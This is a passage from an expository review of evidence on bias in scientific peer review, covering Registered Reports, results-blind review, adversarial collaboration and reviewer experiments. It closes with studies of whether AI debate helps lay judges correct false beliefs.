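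Under Registered Reports, referees can still reject a study because they dislike its question. A referee who considers telepathy impossible can reject a well-designed telepathy experiment as a waste of time, and a behaviourist can say that nobody needs another study of whether rewards do harm. Referees' beliefs then affect which studies scientists run, and the published literature has no record of the ones that referees stopped.

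### Trials of results-blind review

Some journals have tried a weaker version that also accepts finished studies, with the results removed from the manuscript. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*, describe a pilot they ran as guest editors of *Comparative Political Studies*. They received 19 submissions and published three. Marginal Revolution's *Results Free Review* (2016) reports that the referees put a lot of time and effort into the theory and the research design. That is encouraging, but the guest editors were assessing their own project and had no ordinary submissions to compare it with. They received no papers from scholars who use qualitative or interpretive methods, which they take as a sign that the procedure may not suit every kind of research.

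Button, Clark and colleagues tested whether a randomised trial of results-blind review would be practical at the journal *BMC Psychology* (*Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*). Referees first saw only the rationale and methods. If the editor accepted the paper in principle, the same referees then read the full version. The editor could reverse the decision only if the results and discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without good reason.

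Authors agreed to take part for 14 of the first 50 research papers submitted. When Button and colleagues reported, six papers had received a first decision, after an average of 46 days compared with the journal's usual 82. Because all 14 went through results-blind review, the study could show that the procedure is workable but not that it reduces bias. Relying on volunteers would also be a problem for any later trial. If authors with disappointing results are keener to hide them from referees, the papers in the scheme will differ from the rest before review.

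### What changed when journals adopted Registered Reports

The larger comparisons use published papers. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scientists often use the format to repeat earlier studies, which might explain some of the failures, but leaving out direct replications raised the 44% only to 50%. An earlier count by Allen and Mehler, summarised in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, found null results in 60% of Registered Reports, five times the rate in ordinary articles.

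Biased selection by journals probably doesn't account for the whole difference. If 44% of psychologists' hypotheses really succeed and every success is published, the literature would show a 96% success rate only if it included about 3% of the failures. Antidepressant research is well known for missing failures, yet about 48% of its negative trials are published, compared with 98% of positive ones. Selection of that strength would raise 44% to only 62%. Unless psychology is far more selective than drug research, other causes must contribute. Researchers writing ordinary papers may analyse their data in several ways until a hypothesis appears to succeed, which the fixed plan of a Registered Report prevents. Researchers may also choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues caution that they did not directly test whether the format reduces bias.

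A more basic weakness of these figures is that they concern positive-outcome bias rather than confirmation bias. A referee's prior belief can favour either outcome, as it did for the psychologists who preferred studies in which astrology failed, so a count of successes doesn't show whether referees have stopped favouring results they agree with. The case that Registered Reports remove the agreement effect rests on their design rather than on measurement, since referees can't react to a result that doesn't exist yet.

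The figures do show that a referee could easily guess the hidden result of a finished study. If submitted papers are like published ones, a referee who assumes the hypothesis was supported will nearly always be right. Mahoney's referees who saw no results may have assumed something similar. With a Registered Report, the same assumption would be wrong more often than right. Results-blind review is therefore more reliable before data collection than after it.

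To compare the quality of Registered Reports with that of ordinary papers, Soderberg and colleagues asked researchers to read full papers in psychology and neuroscience and rate them on 19 criteria, without knowing which were Registered Reports. The Registered Reports did at least as well as ordinary papers on every criterion, according to *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine*. The raters could see the results, so any preference for positive findings would have counted against the Registered Reports. But authors chose the format themselves, and careful authors may be more willing to use it, particularly since, as *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* notes, researchers regard it as time-consuming. Randomised evidence is rare throughout this area. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* reviewed 105 studies and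 found only five randomised experiments.

### Imagining the opposite result

Most journals review finished studies with the results visible. An easier change than hiding the results would be to ask each referee how she would have judged the study if the results had been the opposite.

Lord and Lepper, who had worked on the 1979 death penalty experiment, tested this idea with Preston in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They ran two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. This may be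 because people already believe they are being fair, so the appeal gives them nothing new to do.

The instruction may work for less welcome reasons, and *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two. People who have thought of a second answer may split the difference between the two answers, or they may feel less certain and move towards the middle of the scale. Either would make biased judgements look better, but it would also weaken correct ones, such as a sceptic's low grade for a telepathy experiment in which she had found a real leak.

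A referee grading a study's methods can avoid this problem by checking the reason for her grade instead of adjusting the grade. If she called eight children too few, she can ask whether she would have said the same if the study had found that rewards worked. An objection that the procedure let the receiver hear the sender holds whatever the study found.

Evidence from experts is mixed, and none of it comes from referees grading scientific studies. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number people have just heard pulls their own estimates toward it. They found that experts in a real-world setting were less affected by the number when asked to list arguments against it. But nobody's reputation depends on such a number.

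The results get worse as people become more attached to one side. Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 law students to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own case. Listing weaknesses reduced bias in their predictions of what a judge would decide, but not in their views of what settlement would be fair. An earlier simulation had found the same exercise highly effective against overconfidence. It failed when other researchers tried it with practising lawyers in real cases. Those researchers suggested that people with more invested in the outcome may resist it.

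Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested a more elaborate procedure in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. They gave a child abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students who had passed a short test on assessing witnesses' credibility. Each participant played an expert hired by the defence, the accessory prosecution or the court. Half used a method from intelligence analysis, in which the analyst compares every hypothesis with every piece of evidence in a table, removes evidence that fits all the hypotheses, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

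Participants hired by the defence emphasised evidence against the witness more than those hired by the accessory prosecution did, although the two groups' overall credibility ratings did not differ significantly. The table made no significant difference to either measure. However, the comparison group followed the standard German procedure, which already requires experts to try to rule out alternative explanations. The experiment therefore shows that adding more structure to that procedure made little difference, but it does not test whether considering alternatives helps. Otzipka and Volbert also recruited fewer than the 206 participants they had planned for, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

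Instructions to look for contrary evidence have failed elsewhere too. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports an experiment on police investigations with 293 participants, in which telling people to try to disprove their beliefs did not make them judge an innocent suspect's guilt more accurately. One explanation in the paper is that brief instructions can't disrupt a settled habit. The present evidence suggests that this procedure would help most when the referee has little at stake and has to answer for a specific criticism. It may be least likely to help referees with a career invested in the answer, whom journals most need to correct.

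### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Opponents can also agree on what counts as a good test before either side knows the result. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and state in advance what each possible result would mean.

Two opponents in the dispute over telepathy made an early attempt to agree on procedures. Ray Hyman, a leading critic of psychic research, and Charles Honorton, a parapsychologist, had been arguing about 28 ganzfeld experiments, the type of study that Koehler later used to test both camps. In *A Joint Communiqué*, Hyman and Honorton (1986) agreed that the experiments showed an overall effect that selective reporting and multiple analyses could not reasonably explain. They still disagreed about how far this was evidence of psychic ability, and said that the final verdict should await stricter experiments by a broader range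 of investigators. They also made joint recommendations on randomisation, judging and feedback, statistics and documentation.

An example with invented numbers shows why standards of this kind matter. A sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that telepathy exists. She accepts that a sound experiment gets the right answer 90% of the time, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the design leaks information to the receiver. If it does, experiments will succeed 90% of the time whether or not telepathy exists. When laboratories keep repeating that design, no number of successes can raise her belief in telepathy above about 3%, because a leak would explain them all. If she had agreed beforehand that the design was leak-proof, three successes in a row would raise her belief to 88%.

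Hyman and Honorton agreed on standards but not on how many successes or failures would settle the matter, and the argument continued after their statement. Hyman responded to later results in *Anomaly or Artifact?* in 1994. Milton and Wiseman reported a lack of replication in 1999, Storm responded in 2001, and Tressoldi published another analysis of more than 40 years of ganzfeld studies in 2024, this time as a Registered Report.

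Shared standards can also show that an objection to the methods was wrong. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole and colleagues (2020) revisited ten psychology replications whose designs the original authors had criticised before data collection. Only one of the ten had found a significant effect. Ebersole and colleagues revised the designs, had experts review them, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories. The typical effect was about equally small in both versions, so the flaws the original authors had pointed to did not explain most of the failures.

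Whether the parties change their minds seems to depend on how easily their theories can accommodate unexpected results. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023 they reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and found that happiness levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people. Both accepted that their earlier conclusions had been incomplete. In the Cogitate Consortium's study (2025), supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions before the researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people. The results contradicted some predictions of each theory, but leading supporters on both sides continued to defend their own.

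The difference resembles Duhem's problem. Killingsworth and Kahneman disagreed about the shape of a curve that could be read from the data. A theory of consciousness predicts brain activity only with further assumptions about where and when to look, and if the prediction fails, its supporters can give up one of those assumptions instead of the theory. Two cases can't show how often adversarial collaborations succeed, but they suggest that the parties need to agree on the supporting assumptions as well as the procedure. Both sides must also be willing to take part, which excludes the opponents who are most certain that the other side has nothing to offer.

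### Whether opposite biases cancel

The most ambitious version of this view requires no special procedure. If a field contains partisans of every theory, each camp will look for flaws in the others' studies, and their biases may cancel out across the field even though no individual overcomes them.

Mahoney's typing error gives a rough idea of how this could work. Of the referees who liked the result, 25% noticed the error, compared with 71% of those who presumably didn't. If two referees read independently and notice errors at those rates, a pair who both like the result will catch the mistake 44% of the time, a pair who both dislike it 92%, and a mixed pair 79%. The mixed pair catches fewer errors than two hostile referees would, but it catches them at the same rate whichever side the paper supports. The rates come from very few referees, so only the pattern deserves any weight.

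This requires an editor to find referees on both sides, which is impossible when a whole field shares a belief. It also requires the two biases to be about equally strong. And catching errors is only part of the job, because scientists who accept that a study is sound may still disagree about what it shows.

Michelini and colleagues (2023) examined that last difficulty in a computer simulation. Their scientists share every result, trust it completely and start with no preference, giving a true hypothesis a probability of 0.5. They differ only in what they think the hypothesis predicts. Each round of the simulation works as follows:

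1. An experiment produces a number of outcomes, each of which is either 1 or 0. The true hypothesis makes them 1 half the time. In the main runs, everyone knows that the rival hypothesis would make them 1 in 60% of cases.
2. Each scientist updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own idea of how often the true hypothesis produces a 1.
3. She then compares notes with colleagues whose beliefs and interpretations are close enough to hers, and adopts the average of their interpretations.
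4. Anyone who has changed her interpretation reassesses all the earlier evidence.

Suppose two scientists each give a hypothesis a 0.5 probability of being true. The first correctly expects it to produce ones in 50% of outcomes, the second expects 30%, and both expect a rival hypothesis to produce them in 60%. An experiment then yields 50 ones in 100 outcomes. The first scientist's belief in the hypothesis rises to 0.89, while the second's falls to about 0.001 because 50 is closer to 60 than to 30. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. With five ones in only 10 outcomes, their beliefs would have been 0.55 and 0.34, which in many versions of the model is close enough for them to keep talking and for the second to correct her interpretation.

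In part of Michelini and colleagues' model, scientists would talk only to colleagues with fairly similar interpretations. Larger experiments made agreement on the truth less likely there, because a large result made scientists' interpretations diverge before they had discussed how to read it. Michelini and colleagues suggest that scientists make a point of discussing what evidence shows with people who disagree. They do not recommend smaller studies, which have well-known disadvantages and occasionally led the whole community in the model to the wrong answer. Adversarial collaboration gets opponents to discuss the evidence at the best time, before a large result arrives.

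Across all the settings they tried, the community agreed on the truth in 78% of runs on average, and how widely the scientists' interpretations differed at the start mattered more than any other single factor. But Michelini and colleagues acknowledge that one of the model's assumptions favours agreement. The initial interpretations are spread evenly around the correct one, so when scientists with opposite errors talk, the average moves towards the truth. Interpretations in a real field may not be spread evenly. If most behaviourists misread the same kind of evidence in the same direction, discussion among them would only make the error more uniform.

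## How large the bias is in real peer review

Mahoney's paper is still among the most cited works on peer review, although its central comparison involved only 26 referees. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments run inside working journals, conferences and funding agencies. He argues that Mahoney showed confirmation bias among referees is possible but not how large it is.

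Part of the problem is that the groups are small. Experiments use different rating scales, so the gap between two groups' average ratings is easier to compare in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary among people who read the same version. In Mahoney's experiment, the gap in methods grades was about 0.8 standard deviations. With so few referees, a much smaller gap would not have been statistically significant.

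If the true gap is 0.4, an experiment of Mahoney's size would produce a significant result only about one time in six, and the estimate in those cases would be roughly double the true gap or more. So if journals mostly publish significant findings, small experiments will make a modest bias look large even when the researchers do everything right.

### One trial, with and without an effect

In 2008 and 2009, Emerson and colleagues sent an invented trial to reviewers for *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. They randomly assigned 238 reviewers to a version with a positive finding or one that reported no difference, and 210 returned a review. Both versions contained deliberate errors. The trial followed CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, according to BioMed Central's *Publication bias* (2009), a report from the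 congress where Seth Leopold presented the results.

Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the no-difference version. These percentages are consistent with groups of 110 and 100, in which three reviewers advised against publishing the positive version and 20 advised against publishing the no-difference version. Reviewers gave the methods an average score of 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version, although the two methods sections were identical.

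Based on the p-value of .005, the gap in methods scores was about 0.4 standard deviations, half of Mahoney's figure, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 0.7. The gap in recommendations was larger. Assuming that reviewers recommend publication when their overall approval passes some threshold, the two groups' approval differed by about 1.1 standard deviations. This estimate is rough because it depends on only three negative verdicts in one group. Abramowitz and Koehler had also found that overall judgements shift more than specific ones.

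Reviewers reported an average of 0.85 planted errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. The result is similar to that for Mahoney's typing error, but from a much larger sample. Reviewers may read a null result more closely. But Boudreau, discussing a similar experiment, points out that such counts measure which errors reviewers mention, not which ones they notice. In that experiment, Baxt and colleagues planted 23 errors in a fake migraine trial. The 203 reviewers failed to mention 68% of the major errors, yet only 15 recommended acceptance. Some of Emerson's reviewers may also have noticed a small error in the positive version and left it out because they had already decided that the paper was good.

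### Why a preference for effects is not agreement

Emerson and colleagues did not compare reviewers by their beliefs about the treatment. Because versions were randomly assigned, surgeons who expected the treatment to work and surgeons who expected it to make no difference were equally likely to receive either one. If each group favoured the version that agreed with them, they would push the difference between the two versions' averages in opposite directions.

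The resulting gap depends on how many reviewers hold each view. If half expect an effect and half do not, their biases cancel out and the experiment shows no gap, however strong the agreement effect is. If 70% expect an effect, the gap is 0.4 (0.7 minus 0.3) times the agreement effect. The agreement effect would then have to be about one standard deviation to produce Emerson's gap in methods scores without any general preference for positive findings. If 90% expect an effect, half a standard deviation would be enough.

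The results are therefore compatible with a large agreement effect or with none. A general preference for positive findings is the simpler explanation, because it requires no assumption about what the surgeons believed. That preference may be partly reasonable when reviewers recommend whether to publish, since a treatment that works could interest more readers than one that makes no difference, but it is harder to defend when they score a study's methods.

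### Conferences, journals and surveys

Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, ran a similar test on 127 reviewers for a psychology conference they had organised in 2015. They gave each reviewer an invented abstract alongside the real submissions. The abstract had four versions, which described the study as original or a replication and its result as statistically significant or not. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose an analysis that gave a striking result.

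*Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, by the pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic, reports that the version with a significant result scored roughly one point higher out of ten on overall recommendation (p = .039). That is about 0.4 standard deviations, with a plausible range from just above zero to 0.7. Reviewers did not distinguish between original studies and replications. Elson and colleagues described the bias as small and thought it unlikely to have much effect on which submissions the conference accepted.

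Neuroskeptic adds that earlier experiments of this kind, including Emerson's, generally found larger effects. Emerson's gap in recommendations was nearly three times the conference's (1.1 versus 0.4), but Emerson's gap in methods scores was about the same size as the conference's gap in recommendations.

The conference figure could overstate or understate the bias at journals. The abstracts had at most 300 words, so reviewers had little besides the result to judge, which could have exaggerated the bias. But the organisers belonged to a group with progressive views on open science, and had invited Neuroskeptic, a critic of publication bias, to give the keynote speech. The group's members may have been unusually careful to treat null results fairly, which would have reduced the bias.

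Epstein (1990) tested journals rather than individual reviewers. He submitted a contrived paper with positive findings to some social work journals and the same paper with negative findings to others, then did the same with comparison groups of journals outside the field. The responses suggested a bias towards the positive version, but he called the quantitative results tentative. He was more confident that few of the social work referees had written knowledgeable or objective reviews.

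Critics objected that he had deceived editors who had not agreed to take part. His method also has statistical problems, because each journal supplies only one decision, which combines the referees' reports with the editor's judgement. And social workers presumably hope that social work helps people, so they probably agreed with the positive finding. A preference for it could be either confirmation bias or a bias towards positive results in general.

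Surveys have found the same preference for studies that find effects. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) found that economists considered studies with null results less publishable, less important and lower in quality than otherwise identical studies with significant results. The economists also thought the null results were less precisely estimated, which was a factual error because the studies were otherwise identical.

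The 271 behavioural scientists in *Scientists' perception of pilot study quality was influenced by statistical significance* (2023) made a similar mistake. They rated abstracts with significant effects as more rigorous and more clearly written, though a significant result doesn't make writing clearer. The ratings look like the halo effect that Mahoney suspected.

### What happens to real submissions

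Reviewers' bias matters less if editors correct for it. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) examined real submissions to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, one of the two journals in Emerson's experiment, and found that it had accepted positive and nonpositive studies at similar rates. When they considered several factors together, only the level of evidence, a ranking of studies by how reliable their design is, was significantly associated with acceptance.

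*Publication bias in editorial decision making* reports another study of real submissions, in which papers with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published as papers with negative ones (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88). Adjusting for the studies' characteristics and quality gave an odds ratio of 1.30 (0.87 to 1.96). At a journal that accepts 20% of papers with negative results, this would mean accepting about 25% of comparable papers with positive ones, with a confidence interval from 18% to 33%.

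The odds ratio for reviewers' recommendations in Emerson's experiment was about 9. Even the bottom of its plausible range, about 2.6, is above the top of the range for real editorial decisions. Editors may have given less weight to their reviewers' preference for positive findings, or may have rejected most papers for reasons unrelated to the result.

Equal acceptance rates can also hide a bias. Researchers who expect journals to reject null results may submit only their strongest null studies. If those papers are better than the average positive paper, a fair journal should accept a larger share of them, and a journal that accepts the two groups at the same rate is penalising null results. Adjusting for quality removes this problem only to the extent that the recorded characteristics capture what makes a paper good. Okike and colleagues thought that orthopaedics might have a shortage of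 nonpositive studies largely because researchers submitted so few, and encouraged them to submit more.

### Welcome and unwelcome conclusions

Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022), in *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*, came closer to measuring agreement. They asked Norwegian social scientists to evaluate two invented studies, which Finseraas describes in the slides *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen?*. One was a randomised trial of dialogue meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. The researchers randomly told each social scientist that the meetings had made people's attitudes either more liberal or less liberal. The other study, about robots in elderly care, served as a control because it had no obvious political side.

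The social scientists rated the design of the refugee study as better and more relevant when the study reported that attitudes had become more liberal. The robot study's conclusion did not affect their ratings of it. Both versions of the refugee study reported an effect, so positive-outcome bias can't explain the result. This finding also differs from those of Abramowitz and of Resch, Ernst and Garrow, because here the conclusion changed how experts rated the design itself.

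According to Finseraas, 82% of Norwegian social scientists support one of four parties on the left, compared with 44% of the electorate, and only 17% oppose a more liberal immigration policy, compared with 47% of the population. A panel of these scientists therefore has few people with opposing views, like Mahoney's panel of behaviourists. Many of the participants would also have known the theory that social contact reduces prejudice, and may have doubted a result because it contradicted that theory.

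### How researchers rated one another's designs

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before they began, the researchers stated whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau report that pro-immigration teams tended to find more positive effects on support, and anti-immigration teams more negative ones.

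That finding is in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates contradict the pattern. When they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was an error and stand by their conclusions.

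Both sides ran many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau found an effect (p < .10) in 88% of 883 versions. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes Auspurg and Brüderl, who found no significant effect in 81 of 84. The results can differ this much because each side chose which versions to run.

The teams' ratings of one another are more relevant to peer review. Four or five other participants graded each design from 1 to 7. They saw a description of the statistical model and the variables, but not the team's name or its results. Designs from moderate teams scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, those from anti-immigration teams 0.03 above, and those from pro-immigration teams 0.33 below. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, so their average is the least certain.

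These scores can't contain an agreement effect, because the raters had no results to agree with. Borjas and Breznau argue that the raters' politics can't explain the differences either, since random assignment gave every design a similar mix of raters. But if most raters lean one way and favour designs that suit their side, those designs will score higher on average even under random assignment. The participants did lean towards immigration, with 31 teams in favour and nine against, yet they gave pro-immigration teams the lowest scores. So favouritism is an unlikely explanation, at least if raters could guess which side a design would suit.

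The raters may have recognised weak designs, or they may have preferred familiar ones. All the teams had begun by reproducing a well-known study that found no effect, and Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that conventional models like that study's may have received the highest scores without being more accurate.

The experiment also recorded what researchers expected to find, separately from what policy they wanted. Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.08 between the two. About 55% of the researchers expected immigration to reduce support for welfare somewhat, regardless of their politics. Hopes and expectations usually go together. Because they were almost unrelated here, reviewers in this field would be good subjects for an experiment that tests the two separately.

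### Schools of thought

Teplitskiy and colleagues (2018), in *The sociology of scientific validity*, looked for partiality in ordinary reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge only whether a study is valid, not whether it is important. They measured how close each reviewer was to the manuscript's authors in the network of scientists who have published together. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. Reviewers rated a manuscript about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4 for each step closer they were to its authors.

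Friendship probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the pattern continued among reviewers who were far from the authors. Someone four steps away has hardly more reason to do the authors a favour than someone five steps away. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the effect to schools of thought, groups of scientists who share views about which methods and arguments are sound.

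Reviewers weren't assigned at random, so the data can't separate several possible causes. A reviewer who is close in the network may agree with the paper's result, use the same methods, or understand the work better, as the grant reviewers in Li's study did. Editors may also choose close and distant reviewers for different kinds of paper. The network also records only who has worked together, and two neuroscientists who publish together can still disagree about the question in a particular manuscript.

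Experiments in which researchers control who reviews what can rule out some of these explanations. Boudreau concludes from such experiments that a reviewer's identity and expertise affect an evaluation more than most changes to procedure do. He also warns that disagreement between specialists isn't necessarily bias, because people trained in different methods notice different things in the same paper.

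### What the better designs support

| Study | Sample | What varied | Did researchers measure beliefs? | Effect on methods or design ratings | Effect on recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney | 26 referees of one journal | Direction of the effect | No | 1.8 points out of 6, about 0.8 SD | 1.4 points out of 6 |
| Epstein | Journals in social work and other fields | Positive or negative findings | No | – | Favoured positive findings, tentatively |
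| Emerson and colleagues | 210 reviewers for two journals | Effect or no difference | No | 8.24 against 7.53, about 0.4 SD | 97.3% against 80.0% |
| Elson and colleagues | 127 conference reviewers | Significant result or not | No | – | About 1 point out of 10, or 0.4 SD |
| Finseraas and colleagues | Norwegian social scientists | Direction of the effect | Known for the profession as a whole | Higher for the liberal conclusion | – |
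| Borjas and Breznau | Designs by 71 teams | Nothing, but the teams' politics differed | Yes, but raters did not see results | Moderate teams 0.68 SD above pro-immigration teams | – |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | 7,981 manuscripts at one journal | Nothing, but reviewers' closeness differed | No | – | 0.11 points per step on a scale from 1 to 4 |

In the two larger experiments in live review, reviewers' preference for papers reporting an effect was about 0.4 standard deviations, measured in methods scores in one and in overall recommendations in the other. If one reviewer reads the version with an effect and another reads the version without one, the first will give the higher score about 61% of the time instead of 50%. Whether the paper reports an effect would account for about 4% of the variation in scores, and the rest would come from other differences between the reviewers. The bias is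 real but much smaller than Mahoney's figures suggest. It could still get a paper rejected at a journal that turns down anything with one lukewarm report.

The better designs don't yet support a numerical estimate of the agreement effect. Mahoney's 0.8 is probably too high, for the statistical reasons above, and he assumed his referees' opinions instead of measuring them. Finseraas and colleagues provide better evidence that experts' ratings of a study's design can depend on whether they like its conclusion, but their participants were answering a survey, not deciding whether to publish a paper. These experiments don't establish either that reviewers are as partial as lay people or that training has made them nearly immune.

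### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would measure reviewers' beliefs, include reviewers from both sides, and use real submissions. With two camps of equal size and two versions of a paper, about 200 reviewers, as many as Emerson and colleagues had, would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an agreement effect of 0.4 standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 would require about 800.

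The trial should also use many papers. Emerson's 210 reviewers all judged the same trial, so the experiment estimates the bias fairly precisely for one manuscript but doesn't show how much it varies between manuscripts. For example, reviewers may find a null result far more suspicious in a small study than in a large one.

The need to deceive reviewers is less of an obstacle to these experiments than it seems. Baxt and colleagues wrote to reviewers two months in advance to say that the journal would assess their work, and let them opt out. Godlee and colleagues tested error detection at the *BMJ* by inserting eight errors into a real paper, with its authors' consent. They told most reviewers that they were part of a study but left one group uninformed, and found no significant difference in how many errors the groups reported. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that reviewers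 behave normally when they know they are being studied.

A journal could also measure the bias without deception. Before sending out a manuscript, the editor could ask potential reviewers which answer to its question they expect and which they would like, then choose two who expect opposite answers. Both would review the same genuine paper. Reviewers on one side might be harsher in general, but averaging over papers with opposite results would cancel that out and leave the effect of a paper's agreement with the reviewer's expectations.

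This design would still have trouble when reviewers hold different beliefs because they know different things, as may have been true of Ernst's investigators of pain treatment. It would also fail in fields where nearly everyone expects the same answer, because the editor could not find a second reviewer who expected a different one.

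## Whether AI debate corrects judges who start with a false belief

Researchers who study AI debate run the kind of experiment that peer review lacks. They ask judges what they believe, show them arguments for both answers, and then ask again. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can count how many false beliefs a debate corrects and how many true ones it weakens.

Three studies have tested this, or something close to it, with human judges. All three recruited judges through the survey platform Prolific or the freelancing site Upwork, and none selected them for expertise in the subjects they judged, so the results apply to lay people. The studies help address a question left open by Michael and colleagues, whose judges had almost no prior belief.

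### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly, and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 with known answers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

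A judge first marked a claim true or false and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. She then had three rounds of exchanges with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, before answering again. There were 448 debates between two copies of the model and 448 consultancies with a single copy. Judges could ask questions in both formats, and the model could cite web pages from a collection that included misinformation.

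| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report in their abstract that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2%. This figure compares the judges' accuracy after debate with their accuracy after consultancy. Compared with their first answers, debate made mainstream judges 6.9 percentage points more accurate and sceptics 7.0 points more accurate. Debate had a bigger advantage over consultancy among mainstream judges because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate, while it made sceptics 5 points more accurate. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

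Mainstream judges did worst when their first answer was right and a consultant argued against it. They kept that answer in 39.5% of those sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. People who distrust health authorities may also be slower to trust an AI that quotes sources, but the experiment did not measure trust.

The rates of harmful reversals, in which a judge abandons a right answer for a wrong one, fit this account. Mainstream judges made such reversals in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics made them in about 11% of debates and 15% of consultancies, but this difference was not reliable.

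Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. A judge who was 50% sure of every answer would score 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. When mainstream judges were wrong both before and after a session, their confidence rose by about 20 points in a consultancy and 10 in a debate.

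However, some of debate's ten-point overall advantage could come from differences in the judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges' first answers in the debates were hardly more accurate than first answers in the consultancies, so they probably knew little more about COVID-19. But they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments.

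The accuracy gap between mainstream and sceptical judges was about 2 points both before and after debate. This is little evidence about whether debate corrects false beliefs, because sceptics were right about most claims before they read anything. For example, someone who thinks masks are useless can still be right that cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. A judge's first answer to each claim is a better measure of whether her prior belief about it was wrong.

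### Weaker beliefs and a start below chance

In a paper accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 participants on ten topics in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and planets around other stars. They chose topics on which most people have only a vague opinion.

The researchers asked each participant a general question, such as whether humans have ever built reliable supersonic aircraft, and grouped participants by whether their belief was true or false. Participants then chose between two specific statements. In one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. In the other, the government funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks reliable supersonic aircraft have never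 existed should find the second more plausible.

Each participant then read one three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the same question again. In the consultancy experiment, each participant questioned one copy of the model instead.

| Judges | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
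| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise in judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = .028), but it starts below the 50% expected from guessing. If all 92 judges had ignored the debate and guessed at random, their accuracy would on average have risen to 50%, a gain more than half as large as the one observed. The final 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing, because 92 random guessers would score at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

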